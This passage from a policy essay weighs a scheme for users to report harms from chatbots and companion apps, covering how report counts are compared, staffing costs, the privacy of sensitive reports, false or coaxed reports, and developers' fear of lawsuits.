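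Readers would need to divide the report counts by each app's number of users, and even then an app may have a high rate because its reporting button is easy to find. Common rules about where the button goes would make comparisons fairer, and a survey of randomly chosen users could be used to estimate how many harms go unreported.

### Cost, privacy and malicious reports

The cost of assessing reports, the most obvious objection, would be small for a large company. If a chatbot has a billion users a month, 1 in 100,000 of them files a report, and each report takes 20 minutes to assess, the company would have 10,000 reports and about 3,300 hours of work a month, enough for roughly 22 full-time staff. Serious cases would take much longer, and a checklist could produce many more reports. A three-person company with a popular companion app could not run such a system alone, so small developers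 would need a shared service, perhaps paid for by a fee on app stores or larger developers.

Privacy is a harder problem. Reports would describe suicide attempts, sexual images and delusions, and the conversations often mention other people who haven't consented. A leak could do more damage than the original harm. The team could reduce the risk by deleting names before analysts read a report and discarding the conversation once the case is closed. Some people still won't report anything if a stranger has to read it.

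Rivals, pranksters and political campaigns would send false reports, and AI can write convincing ones. If enough reports automatically removed an app, competitors could use false reports to take it down. A report should therefore trigger a check, and the app should be removed only after the team has confirmed the problem or when the danger is too urgent to wait. Checking conversation records would quickly expose many fabricated reports. If someone had deliberately coaxed a chatbot into a dangerous reply, the reply would be real, but the record would show the coaxing.

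Developers also have a reason not to look for harm, because a file of confirmed reports would help anyone who later sued them, as eight US states have sued OpenAI. Confidentiality makes companies and witnesses more willing to report, and SB 53 relies on it, but a confidential report can't warn a parent who is choosing an app. Publishing the number of reports for each product while keeping individual reports private would give the parent some information, but it would make developers somewhat less candid.
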